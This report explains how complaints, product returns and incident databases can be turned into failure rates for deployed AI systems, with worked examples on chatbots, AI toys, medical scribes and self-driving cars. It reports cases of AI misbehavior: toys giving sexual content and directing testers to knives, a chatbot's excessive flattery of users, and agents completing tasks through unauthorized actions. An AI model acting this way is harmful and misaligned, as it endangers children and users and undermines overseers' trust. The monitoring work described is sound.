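# Treating user complaints and product returns as statistical evidence of AI misbehavior

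## What complaints and returns record

Companies that sell cars, drugs and household appliances learn about hidden defects partly from their customers. A statistician who knows how many units are in use can sometimes infer from warranty claims, complaints and returns that a product has a defect before engineers find the cause. AI systems now reach the public in much the same way, as chatbots, agents that carry out tasks, and components of cars and toys. Their users also complain, leave ratings, open support tickets and return products. It is an open question whether these records can expose a rare tendency to misbehave that the developer neither intended nor found in testing. There are few records relative to the amount of use, many concern something other than misbehavior, and the people who submit them are not a random sample of those who had trouble.

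### A complaint and a returned toy

Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. A man asks a chatbot what to do about the daily blood-pressure tablet he missed yesterday. The chatbot recommends taking two tablets at once. He checks the leaflet, which warns against a double dose, and writes to the company: "Dangerous advice about my medicine." A mother returns a talking plush fox to an online shop three weeks after buying it. On the return form she ticks "not as expected" and adds "talked to my daughter about knives".

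The complaint, if accurate, shows that one answer was wrong. It doesn't show whether the chatbot tends to give this advice or gave it once by chance, whether the man's wording mattered, which version of the model produced the answer, or how many people asked the same thing that day and got a correct reply. The returned fox can be examined, but this may reveal little, because in many such toys the model that composes the speech runs on a remote server, while the toy itself contains a microphone, a loudspeaker and a network connection. If the shop's staff record only the ticked box, the return will look the same in their records as one for a fox that was the wrong color.

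The fox has real counterparts. In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, published tests of seven chatbot toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of the seven gave sexually explicit answers and directed the testers to dangerous objects. One, a $120 panda, listed ten places in the house to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who tries such a toy for five minutes may well test it while the filters still work. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Amazon had removed some AI toys from its site, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, after more than 150 organizations and experts had asked it to.

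### Faults, failures and reports

Reliability engineers distinguish faults from failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the judged or presumed cause. A fault can exist for a long time without causing a failure. For an AI system, a behavioral fault is a standing tendency to act in an unwanted way under some conditions, and a failure is one occasion when the system acts that way in use. A tendency to recommend double doses would be a fault, and the answer the man received would be one failure caused by it. An emergent fault is a behavioral fault that nobody designed and that testing before release did not predict.

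Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for a chatbot than for a gearbox. Avižienis and his co-authors accept that a service can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification described the function badly. Nobody has written a complete specification of what a chatbot should answer, so a complaint is sometimes the first statement of what the correct service would have been. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Under the definitions above, ten double-dose answers are ten failures caused by one fault.

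A report is a complaint, rating, support ticket, warranty claim or return that a user submits. A false report describes a failure that did not happen or that had another cause. If the fox's microphone was defective and the software misheard a question about lives as one about knives, the mother's report is honest but still false for anyone studying the model. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, measured in conversations, tasks, miles or whatever unit suits the product. The base rate is how often an event occurs per unit of exposure when the suspected fault is absent. A chatbot whose advice on missed doses was always right would still draw some complaints of dangerous medical advice from people who misread an answer or whose doctor had told them something different. The reporting rate is the share of failures that lead to a report.

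### Why a shared model differs from a worn part

Mechanical wear varies from unit to unit. Bearings leave the factory with slightly different diameters, some wear out sooner than others, and a mechanic who opens a returned gearbox can find the damage. In *What Makes Software Special*, Caulkins (2004) argued that software flaws resemble design errors, which are present in every copy, not just in the occasional defective one. His example is a GM pickup truck that burned in crashes because its design placed the fuel tanks outside the frame's side rails, a flaw that careful assembly could not have corrected.

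AI products from different brands may share a fault, since many manufacturers can build on one company's model. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's staff no substantive vetting questions when they signed up for developer access; only Anthropic asked what they intended to build. PIRG then made a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each time. Reports from every product that uses a model are evidence about the same tendency and can together form a large sample, but each maker sees only the reports about its own toy.

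A fault of this kind also appears only with some inputs. Caulkins observed that if a car starts at 10 degrees Fahrenheit and at 30, its owner can expect it to start at 20. But a program that handles two inputs correctly may still fail on one between them. Generative models can also, by chance, answer the same question differently, so even someone who has the man's exact words may need many attempts to get the double-dose advice again.

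Finally, a remote update can remove or change the fault. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, describes FoloToy's Kumma bear. In PIRG's 2025 tests, the bear produced highly inappropriate conversation, and FoloToy suspended sales and strengthened the safeguards. In its 2026 report, PIRG found the earlier problems fixed, though it was now less clear which AI model generated the bear's conversation. A technician who switches on a returned fox in February may be testing a different system from the one a child used in December. More generally, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat a change of software or policy as a repair, and hold that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change.

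### How many reports to expect

A short formula connects the fault, which nobody observes directly, to the reports, which somebody can count:

expected reports = N × [p × d × r + (1 − p) × f]

N is the number of uses, p is the probability that a use ends in a failure, d is the chance that the user notices the failure, r is the chance that a user who notices it reports it, and f is the probability of a false report from a use without a failure. The first term in the brackets covers true reports and the second covers false ones. The reporting rate is d × r.

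Suppose people have one million conversations about medicines with the chatbot in a month, and one in 10,000 contains the double-dose advice, making 100 failures. Half of the users who receive the advice notice that it is wrong, and 2% of those 50 complain, which produces one complaint. One conversation in 100,000 leads to a false complaint of dangerous advice, which adds about ten more. The company therefore receives about 11 complaints, when it would have received about 10 without the fault. Ordinary variation from month to month would hide that difference.

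| Situation | Failures | True reports | False reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations | 100 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Fault in 1 of 1,000 conversations | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fault in 1 of 10,000, and 20% of those who notice complain | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The failure rate in the third row is ten times that in the second, but complaints less than double. The fourth row has the same total as the third, but there the chatbot is no worse than before and more people complain, perhaps because a newspaper has written about bad medical advice from chatbots. The total alone is not enough to distinguish these two situations, because p, d and r enter the first term only as a product.

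Anyone who knows the other quantities can turn the formula round and solve for the failure rate:

p = (reports / N − f) / (d × r − f)

With 20 reports and the third row's reporting behavior, this gives one in 1,000. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) derives a result of the same form by splitting reports into those from people who suffered a harm and those from people who did not, then solving for the rate of harm among a group of users. The calculation requires true reports to be more likely than false ones, so d × r must exceed f. It also requires values for d × r and f, which the paper notes cannot be estimated directly from the reports.

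Estimating d takes care because it is the chance of noticing a failure among the uses that fail, which may be far from the average chance across all uses. Suppose that in 90% of a million sessions with the fox, the child plays briefly near an adult, the filters hold, and the adult would notice 80% of any failures. In the other 10%, the child talks to the toy alone for an hour, one session in 1,000 fails, and an adult learns of 5% of the failures. That makes 100 failures, of which adults notice five. An analyst who applied the average chance of noticing, 72.5%, would expect adults to notice about 72 and would take the small number of complaints as proof that the toy is safe.

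### What three older fields contribute

Other industries have worked on parts of this equation for decades. Warranty analysts usually know how many units the company has sold and when, so they can compare failures by age and by production batch. They have traditionally analysed product lifetimes, and *Big Data and Reliability Applications* (Hong, Zhang and Meeker, 2018) adds records of how and where customers use a product and the free text in warranty databases. Drug-safety officials often do not know N. They rely on voluntary reports from doctors and patients, which they search for unusual patterns, such as a side effect that turns up with one drug more often than with others. They call such a pattern a signal, which justifies an investigation but does not yet confirm a fault. Engineers developed reliability growth modelling for products still under repair, to assess whether the failure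 rate falls as fixes accumulate.

Pan and his co-authors think most of this applies to AI once engineers reinterpret the terms, for instance by measuring exposure in tool calls or task-hours. But their analysis of field data covers self-driving cars, for which test operators in California report mileage. Records for chatbots and agents rarely include exposure, so the counts usually can't be converted into rates.

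### The case for collecting individual reports

All three fields depend on somebody gathering the reports in the first place. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that AI systems should have a mechanism for this, and set three requirements for it:

- People who use a particular system, or whom it affects, submit reports about specific experiences with it.
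- An administrator aggregates the reports over time, in order to evaluate the system's behavior in detail.
- Certain results of that evaluation lead the administrator to act.

The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity, and each has different options. A developer can withdraw a model version, a hospital can change its guidelines for staff, and a charity can go to the press or to court. Most existing mechanisms don't meet all three requirements. Public incident databases collect mainly news stories about many different systems, and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, usually deal with each flaw separately. No public mechanism that meets all three appears to be in mainstream use for AI.

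Their first argument is that users find failures that testers did not think to look for before release, because users bring their own trades, languages and medical histories. For example, clinicians might tell a hospital that its AI system for writing up appointments tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The best-known case is ChatGPT's excessive flattery of its users in April 2025, which OpenAI reversed after about a week of public complaints. As Dai and colleagues in effect concede, this case is weak evidence that complaints reveal rare faults, because the problem seemed to affect everyone and made entertaining posts, while many serious flaws do neither. Sidhu and her co-authors cite more direct evidence of what automated monitoring misses, a study of production incidents at generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported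 38.3% of the incidents. However, such incidents include more than behavioral faults.

The worked example suggests that complaints are useful even to a developer that holds every conversation and has a tool for studying them, such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups chat transcripts by topic to find unexpected kinds of use. One conversation in 10,000 contained the double-dose advice, but one complaint in 11 concerned it, so a reviewer who reads complaints encounters the fault roughly 900 times as often as one who reads transcripts at random. The transcripts also contain the 99 failures that nobody reported, and a reviewer who has learned from one complaint what to look for can search for them.

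The second argument is that aggregation makes reports actionable, because one person's bad experience does not show that the system has a problem. Dai and colleagues compare two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the collected complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System instead look for side effects that people report abnormally often after a particular vaccine. Doctors were the first to notice cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the collected reports later helped establish that the added risk fell on younger men. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two agencies also differ in their powers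 and subject, and because in the myocarditis case aggregation refined a suspicion that individual doctors had already raised.

The authors acknowledge several weaknesses in the data. Reports are one-sided, organized groups can flood a system with them, and people may not know that they can report or may not bother. A developer that runs its own reporting system can ignore or conceal the findings, while an outsider often lacks both lasting funds and inside information. In the case of the returned fox, the records are also divided among three companies. The shop has the return form and the purchase record, the toymaker has any complaints sent to it directly, and the model supplier knows when it changed the model but may not know that the fox exists if it asked for as little information at sign-up as PIRG found.

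## Turning complaints and returns into failure rates

An analyst who has gathered such records still has only a pile of complaints, tickets and return forms. To turn it into a rate, the analyst writes a definition of the failure, sorts the reports by what they describe, merges those about the same event, attaches the version and settings of the system, and divides by exposure:

report rate = distinct reports that fit the definition / exposure

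Both numbers must cover the same product, version and period. The result is a rate of reports, and it becomes a failure rate only after the correction for false and missing reports described earlier. That correction can't fix an inaccurate count.

### Writing the failure definition

"Dangerous advice about my medicine" is too vague to count. A usable definition might cover any answer that tells someone who missed a dose to take two together, although the leaflet for that medicine warns against it. The definition has to mention the leaflet because leaflets differ. It must also settle borderline answers, such as one that mentions a double dose but sends the user to a pharmacist first. Pan and colleagues want engineers to define the event before they collect data. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the question to a person. They also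 count unacceptable methods as failures, such as when an agent finishes a task by taking an action nobody authorized. Users who see only the finished task can't report that, so complaints mostly cover failures that are visible in the result.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a four-part template that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For the chatbot, an analyst might ask how many of the conversations each month in which a user asks about a missed dose contain advice to take two. The template requires the analyst to choose a denominator as well as a failure to count. It also comes with a check: if many more reports match part of the question than match all of it, the definition may be too narrow. For example, an analyst who counted only tablets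 might find that most complaints concerned injections.

Some faults produce no single event that a user could report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no doctor could tell this from one patient, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still not have it. Finding the fault requires comparing the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

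### Sorting free text

Two people with a fixed list of categories can sort a few hundred reports consistently. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two investigators independently classified manufacturers' safety notices under 27 standard problem codes. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The list has separate codes for problems of use, insufficient information and cases where nobody identified a problem, so an analyst can keep unclear reports out of the count of defects without deleting them.

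Large collections of complaints need to be analyzed with software. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with physicians' comments about an AI scribe, a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The study was an early application of aggregated individual reporting, a proposal also led by Jessica Dai. It covered 50,123 appointments with 470 physicians in a large US hospital system. The physicians left written comments on 467 of the appointments, or fewer than 1%.

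The researchers used the language model Sentence-BERT to convert each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings received similar numbers. A second program, BERTopic, grouped comments with similar numbers and marked those that fitted no group as noise. The researchers then read the groups and removed those unrelated to safety, which contained praise, sentence fragments, the single word "comprehensive", and compliments on the scribe's spelling of "restless legs". They regrouped the remaining 390 comments. In a further run, described below, they kept at most ten comments from each physician.

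| | First pass | Second pass | At most ten per physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments analyzed | 467 | 390 | 101 |
| Medication errors | 54 | 72 | 21 |
| Sleep medicine | 50 | 67 | 13 |
| Marked as noise | 148 | 0 | 17 |

(The published group sizes for the first pass add up to 482, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

In the first pass, the software marked 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although some clearly described safety problems, such as invented information and statements attributed to the wrong person. The second pass grouped all the remaining comments and separated the types of error more clearly. But marking comments as noise is a serious problem for anyone looking for rare faults, because a method that groups similar comments will tend to discard a comment about a failure that only one doctor noticed. Someone should therefore read the comments marked as noise, or at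 least a sample of them.

The number of medication errors also rose by a third between the two passes, from 54 to 72, with no new complaints. A company that changed its sorting method between January and February could mistake such a jump for a decline in the product, so the analyst has to sort the old reports again whenever the method changes.

How well software sorts depends on the text. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, summarized short comments reasonably well, especially after the clustering had grouped related ones. For official reports on medical devices from several countries, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, found that automated language processing was not accurate enough, and they went back to reading by hand and to sampling. Simple keyword searches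 can make even more basic errors. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a review of reports on a heart treatment, warns that its search did not detect negation, so a report stating that a patient had no stroke might count as a stroke.

### Counting reporters as well as reports

The second-largest group of complaints in the scribe study, 67 of 390, concerned sleep medicine. Doctors complained that the notes omitted symptoms of sleep disorders and the sleep center's telephone number. Dai and colleagues attribute the group to what appears to be one sleep specialist who commented a great deal, and they conclude only that such problems occurred, not that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine.

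To limit the influence of prolific commenters, the researchers capped each physician at ten comments. The group of comments about sleep shrank to 13, so at least two physicians had written about the subject. Only five physicians exceeded the cap. If the published totals cover the same data, these five wrote roughly 339 of the 390 comments, and everyone else in the hospital system wrote the other 51. The share of comments about medication errors changed little, from 18% to 21%, so that finding does not seem to depend on the most prolific doctors. However, the cap discards unusual comments, because the researchers kept the ten closest to each physician's average.

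Counting the people as well as the comments guards against this problem without throwing anything away. Suppose two groups contain 60 comments each. In group A, 20 doctors wrote one comment and 20 wrote two. In group B, one doctor wrote 58 and two others wrote one each. An analyst can express the difference as an effective number of reporters:

effective reporters = (total comments)² / sum of (comments per person)²

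Group A has 3,600 / 100 = 36 effective reporters, and group B has 3,600 / 3,366, or about 1.1. With so few effective reporters in group B, the analyst can't yet separate the scribe's performance from one person's habits. The complaints may still be true. The prolific doctor may be the only sleep specialist who uses the scribe, and so the only person able to see the fault. Comments on 58 different appointments are evidence of 58 failures, even if they all come from one doctor. The next step is to read the scribe's notes for other sleep specialists.

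### What return codes mix together

Most shops ask customers to choose a reason code from a list when they return a product, so returns are already sorted into categories. Companies have long used these codes for planning. *Reason‐code based model to forecast product returns* describes a method for consumer electronics that splits incoming returns by code, forecasts each group and adds up the results. Forecasting only requires customers to use the codes consistently, but an analyst looking for defects also needs the chosen code to be the real reason for the return.

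A return often doesn't mean that the product was faulty. In *Return Reasons. What's the chance of Amazon ever fixing this?*, a thread on Amazon's forum for sellers, a seller complains that the list of reasons has no option for customers who have simply changed their mind, so they choose one that isn't true. Another participant replies that the chosen reason is "only advisory". That is one seller's experience, but surveys also find that many returned products work. Chain Store Age's *This is why so many non-defective consumer electronics products are returned* cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that 68% of consumer electronics returns had no fault found. It also reports a survey by TechSee, a company that sells AI-based customer support, in which 65% of respondents said they decide early on to return working electronics because of frustration or confusion while unpacking, installing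 or first using them. TechSee's *2019 Consumer Electronics Survey* polled more than 3,000 US consumers. TechSee has a commercial interest in the results, and the figures predate today's AI products.

The label "no fault found" is particularly misleading for an AI toy. A technician who tests the returned fox's hardware may find nothing wrong and give it the same label as toys whose owners couldn't set up the Wi-Fi. If a retailer excludes all these returns as customer confusion, it will exclude behavioral faults too.

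When return codes are this coarse, the failure rate should be reported as a range. Suppose the toymaker sells 10,000 foxes and 200 buyers return theirs as "not as expected". Twelve add a comment about something the toy said, 68 describe another problem, such as the color, and 120 write nothing. Between 12 and 132 of these returns concern the fox's behavior, or 0.12% to 1.32% of units sold. Other returns caused by its behavior may be filed under different codes. A box for "said something inappropriate" would narrow the range with little effort, but the toymaker would have to add it before the returns come in.

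### Merging duplicates and splitting bundles

One failure can produce several reports. The mother might return the fox, email the toymaker and post a one-star review, and if nobody connects the three, the failure is counted three times. Ren and colleagues collected safety notices about AI medical devices from regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 686 relevant notices, only 179 were left after they removed duplicates, so the uncorrected count was almost four times the corrected one.

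Identifying duplicate reports takes judgment. For *Adverse events associated with full-thickness resection devices in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, two researchers marked suspected duplicates, and a third checked them without knowing what the first two had decided. The team also read the descriptions and corrected wrong problem codes. Conversation numbers make duplicates much easier to identify in chatbot complaints, because two complaints about the same answer carry the same number. Similar wording alone doesn't prove that complaints are duplicates. If ten users separately complain that a chatbot advised a double dose, software that removes near-identical text could wrongly reduce their complaints to one.

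The opposite mistake is to count a report covering many events as one event. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in a US user who sought support. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports. The model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 12 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, because some summarized the experience of many users. One of these was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users were affected. Three other entries described safety tests, which this report does not define as failures in use. A chart of entries would show a sixfold increase, and a chart of estimated conversations would show an increase of at least five thousand times. Neither would show a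 trend in how chatbots behave, since a single company statement accounts for much of the difference.

### Attaching the version, and what missing fields prevent

A count can mislead when it combines different systems. Pan and colleagues want each event record for an agent to include the model version, the tools and documents the agent could use, its memory and its permissions. Updates are common even among medical devices, which regulators watch more closely than chatbots. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had received software-version updates. Few users know which model answered them, so the software has to attach the version and other system details when they submit a complaint.

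Such details are often missing from the medical device reports collected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they recurred. The FDA has published these reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. None gave the location of the event, which was missing from about 90% of reports across all medical devices in the database. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with about 22% across all devices, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with about 13%. Babic and colleagues also state that 73% of the AI reports omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, although the counts they print come to 65%.

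When reports omitted the location, nobody could see whether failures clustered in certain hospitals or populations, which matters because AI devices may work well for one group of patients and badly for another. A report without a date can't be matched to a software version. Without knowing who had reported, regulators and manufacturers struggled to judge the reporter's expertise and credibility. Manufacturers couldn't always get the missing information afterwards. DarioHealth, which sells a blood glucose monitor, noted in one case that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting and that it had too little information to investigate.

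The completed fields were not always right. In both reports classified as deaths, the caller had not linked the death to the monitor. In another case, the manufacturer reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, but later traced the error to a human analyst. Many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. Someone who counted event types without reading the descriptions would have blamed the AI for all of these.

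Even the number of reports varies between studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives 489 adverse events for 36 devices, about half of Babic and colleagues' total. As Ong and colleagues point out, most regulators' databases don't mark which devices use AI, so each research team has to match reports to its own list of AI devices. Among the 266 events in a third study, described in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. The same reports could support failure rates that differ severalfold, depending on whether a data problem such as a blurred scan counts as a failure of the AI.

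A better database will not supply information that is missing from the reports. In March 2026 the FDA launched a combined system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates and scheduled it to replace MAUDE in May. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the launch did not change what companies must submit.

### Choosing the denominator

The number of complaints can rise because a product has become worse or because people are using it more. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes the TruDi system, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. The FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of problems before the manufacturer added AI to the system, and received at least 100 afterwards. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but calculating a failure rate requires the number of operations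 surgeons performed with each version, which MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, does not record.

Where exposure is known, dividing failure counts by it can reverse a ranking. Pan and colleagues compared disengagements, or occasions when a car left autonomous mode, among self-driving test cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven far more miles, so Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles compared with Waymo's 0.083.

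For a chatbot the choice is less obvious. In this invented example, the same complaints about double-dose advice produce a rising, a flat and a falling rate:

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of double-dose advice | 20 | 40 |
| Users | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Conversations about medicines | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Questions about a missed dose | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 users | 10 | 20 |
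| Reports per million conversations | 20 | 20 |
| Reports per 10,000 missed-dose questions | 10 | 6.7 |

All three rates are correct. The number of affected people per 100,000 users matters to a health official, and it has doubled because people use the chatbot more. The last row is the one to use for judging whether the model has become worse, because the chatbot has little opportunity to make this mistake unless someone asks about a missed dose. However, the company needs a program to recognize such questions, and any change to the program changes the rate. The denominator also leaves out double-dose advice that comes up in conversations about something else, such as jet lag.

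Each common unit hides some variation. A user may open the chatbot once a month or fifty times a day. Conversations vary in length, which matters for toys whose filters weaken as a child keeps talking. A redesign that keeps one conversation open for weeks will also raise the rate per conversation, even if the model stays the same. An agent's task can take ten seconds or a whole day and involve one tool call or hundreds, so task-hours or tool calls may be fairer units. A mile on an empty freeway offers fewer chances to fail than a mile of city traffic. The unit should count the opportunities for the specific fault being measured. If an agent sometimes deletes the wrong file, the natural denominator is the number of deletions it attempts.

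Outsiders usually have none of these figures and must build a substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates deepfake use from the stars that developers gave eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars weighted less. From February to September 2025, the AI Incident Database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period the paper analyzed. After adjustment for the tools' increased popularity, the risk appeared to be back near its historical average. The paper leaves open whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or estimated use had simply grown faster than recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range for exposure or harm spans more than a factor of 100.

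### Press reports against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare incomplete reports with a fuller record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with entries on autonomous vehicles in the AI Incident Database. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting the counts by two months to allow for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

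The researchers also used the number of incidents and its recent trend to sort each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemic monitoring, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases based on the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, far below the 0.80 that Ren and colleagues' two coders reached.

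The sources can move in opposite directions. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the press-based database rose over the following months because journalists were writing about Cruise. An analyst with only the press record might have concluded that the suspension had made the roads more dangerous.

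These numbers are an imperfect comparison because the sources cover different events. The press-based database includes other states, Teslas under human supervision, and an incident involving directions from the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The California record includes minor collisions that no journalist would report. Even perfect records of such different events might correlate weakly. The phases could not match in the 46 months when the database had no incident and California had at least one collision. In the other 39 months, they matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. The paper also describes January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, but that period contains 74. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, though correcting the dates seems unlikely to make such a weak match strong.

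Abraham and colleagues reply that people who know the industry can still use the press record. They set aside the Tesla incidents, concentrated on California and read the individual stories. From these they identified Waymo's first reported collision there in 2016, Cruise's arrival in the database in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. In the mandatory record, risk was greatest between the last two dates. This is a reasonable case for reading reports as well as counting them. It is weaker as a test of expert judgment, because they made the identification themselves, in a paper that also analyzes the California data, rather than asking an independent panel. It also relies on their assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in risk come mainly from changes in miles driven. They acknowledge that they found changes in how widely companies deployed the cars. It is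 therefore still unclear whether an expert could tell from such stories that the cars themselves had started to drive worse.

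## Estimating how many failures go unreported

Even a careful count of complaints omits every failure that nobody complained about. Some users never notice the failure, which lowers d, the chance of noticing, in the formula for expected reports. Others notice but don't tell the company, which lowers r, the chance that someone who notices will report it. Some users like what the system did and praise it. The formula has no term for this praise, which can raise a product's ratings while its behavior gets worse.

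### Failures that pass without comment

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model classified 62,557 of the conversations as containing a failure, under a broad definition that included plausible answers to a question the user hadn't meant to ask. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12% the user clearly did, for instance by correcting the chatbot or expressing frustration, and the other 9% were mixed.

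The 79% probably overstates how much people overlook. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to object. Among the longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. Those failures still include both mistakes that users missed and ones they noticed but didn't mention. An overt sign also isn't the same as a report, because the company will learn that someone typed "that's wrong" to the chatbot only if it searches its transcripts.

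Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. This result shows that newer models fail less often, but because no user read the new answers, it doesn't show that today's users overlook as much as before.

Users' chance of noticing a failure also depends on the subject. Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where many users are experts and can check whether the code works. Someone asking what to do about a missed pill usually can't test the answer this way.

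### What the scribe comments imply

In the hospital scribe study by Dai and colleagues, physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 physicians wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151, nearly a third of the total. The other 415 may still have been dissatisfied, because a physician can correct an error in a note without reporting it.

Calculating a reporting rate from the comments also requires knowing how many notes contained errors. The hospital study doesn't give that figure, but *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives one from elsewhere. The researchers had three commercial scribes write notes for the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients, 45 were American outpatient encounters from a research collection, and the researchers wrote the other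 40. They fed the audio or transcripts through the products, so the notes didn't come from live clinical use and no real patient was involved.

An AI model searched the 565 notes for errors and found 5,898 candidates. Two other AI models reviewed them, with instructions to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two clinicians also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed into the samples. Either the AI reviewers were too strict, or clinicians who are asked to check a suspected error tend to agree that it is one.

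If 31.3% of the hospital's notes had contained a failure, there would have been about 15,700 such notes, and the 467 comments would imply a reporting rate of 3.0%. Leaving out the 77 comments that Dai and colleagues judged unrelated to safety lowers the rate to 2.5%. The estimate depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge the notes. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of their notes again under different standards, the share with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%.

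| Assumed share of notes with a failure | Failed notes among 50,123 | Implied rate, all 467 comments | Implied rate, 390 safety comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% (without invented identities and dates) | 12,400 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 28% (strictest standard) | 14,000 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 31.3% (main result) | 15,700 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 97% (most lenient standard) | 48,600 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The table is only an illustration, because its two sources differ in more than the standard of review. The hospital's comments were about a product called Abridge and were made between June 2024 and October 2025, while Fox and colleagues tested three unnamed products in the summer of 2026. If scribes improved in between, the hospital's notes contained more failures than the table assumes and the true reporting rate was lower. On the other hand, the tested products had no patient records, and a scribe that can look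 up a patient's name is less likely to invent one. The two sources also define failures differently. A physician might comment on a clumsy phrase that the AI reviewers would have rejected as trivial, and say nothing about a missing allergy.

### Reporting rates for drug side effects

Drug safety researchers have measured the same kind of under-reporting many times. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects, for example in a hospital, and then calculated the share that never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

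The median reporting rate is 6%, and the middle range is 2% to 18%. Ten genuine reports could therefore represent about 170 failures, or anywhere from 56 to 500. Multiplying every report count by 17, the multiplier based on the median, would give a false impression of precision.

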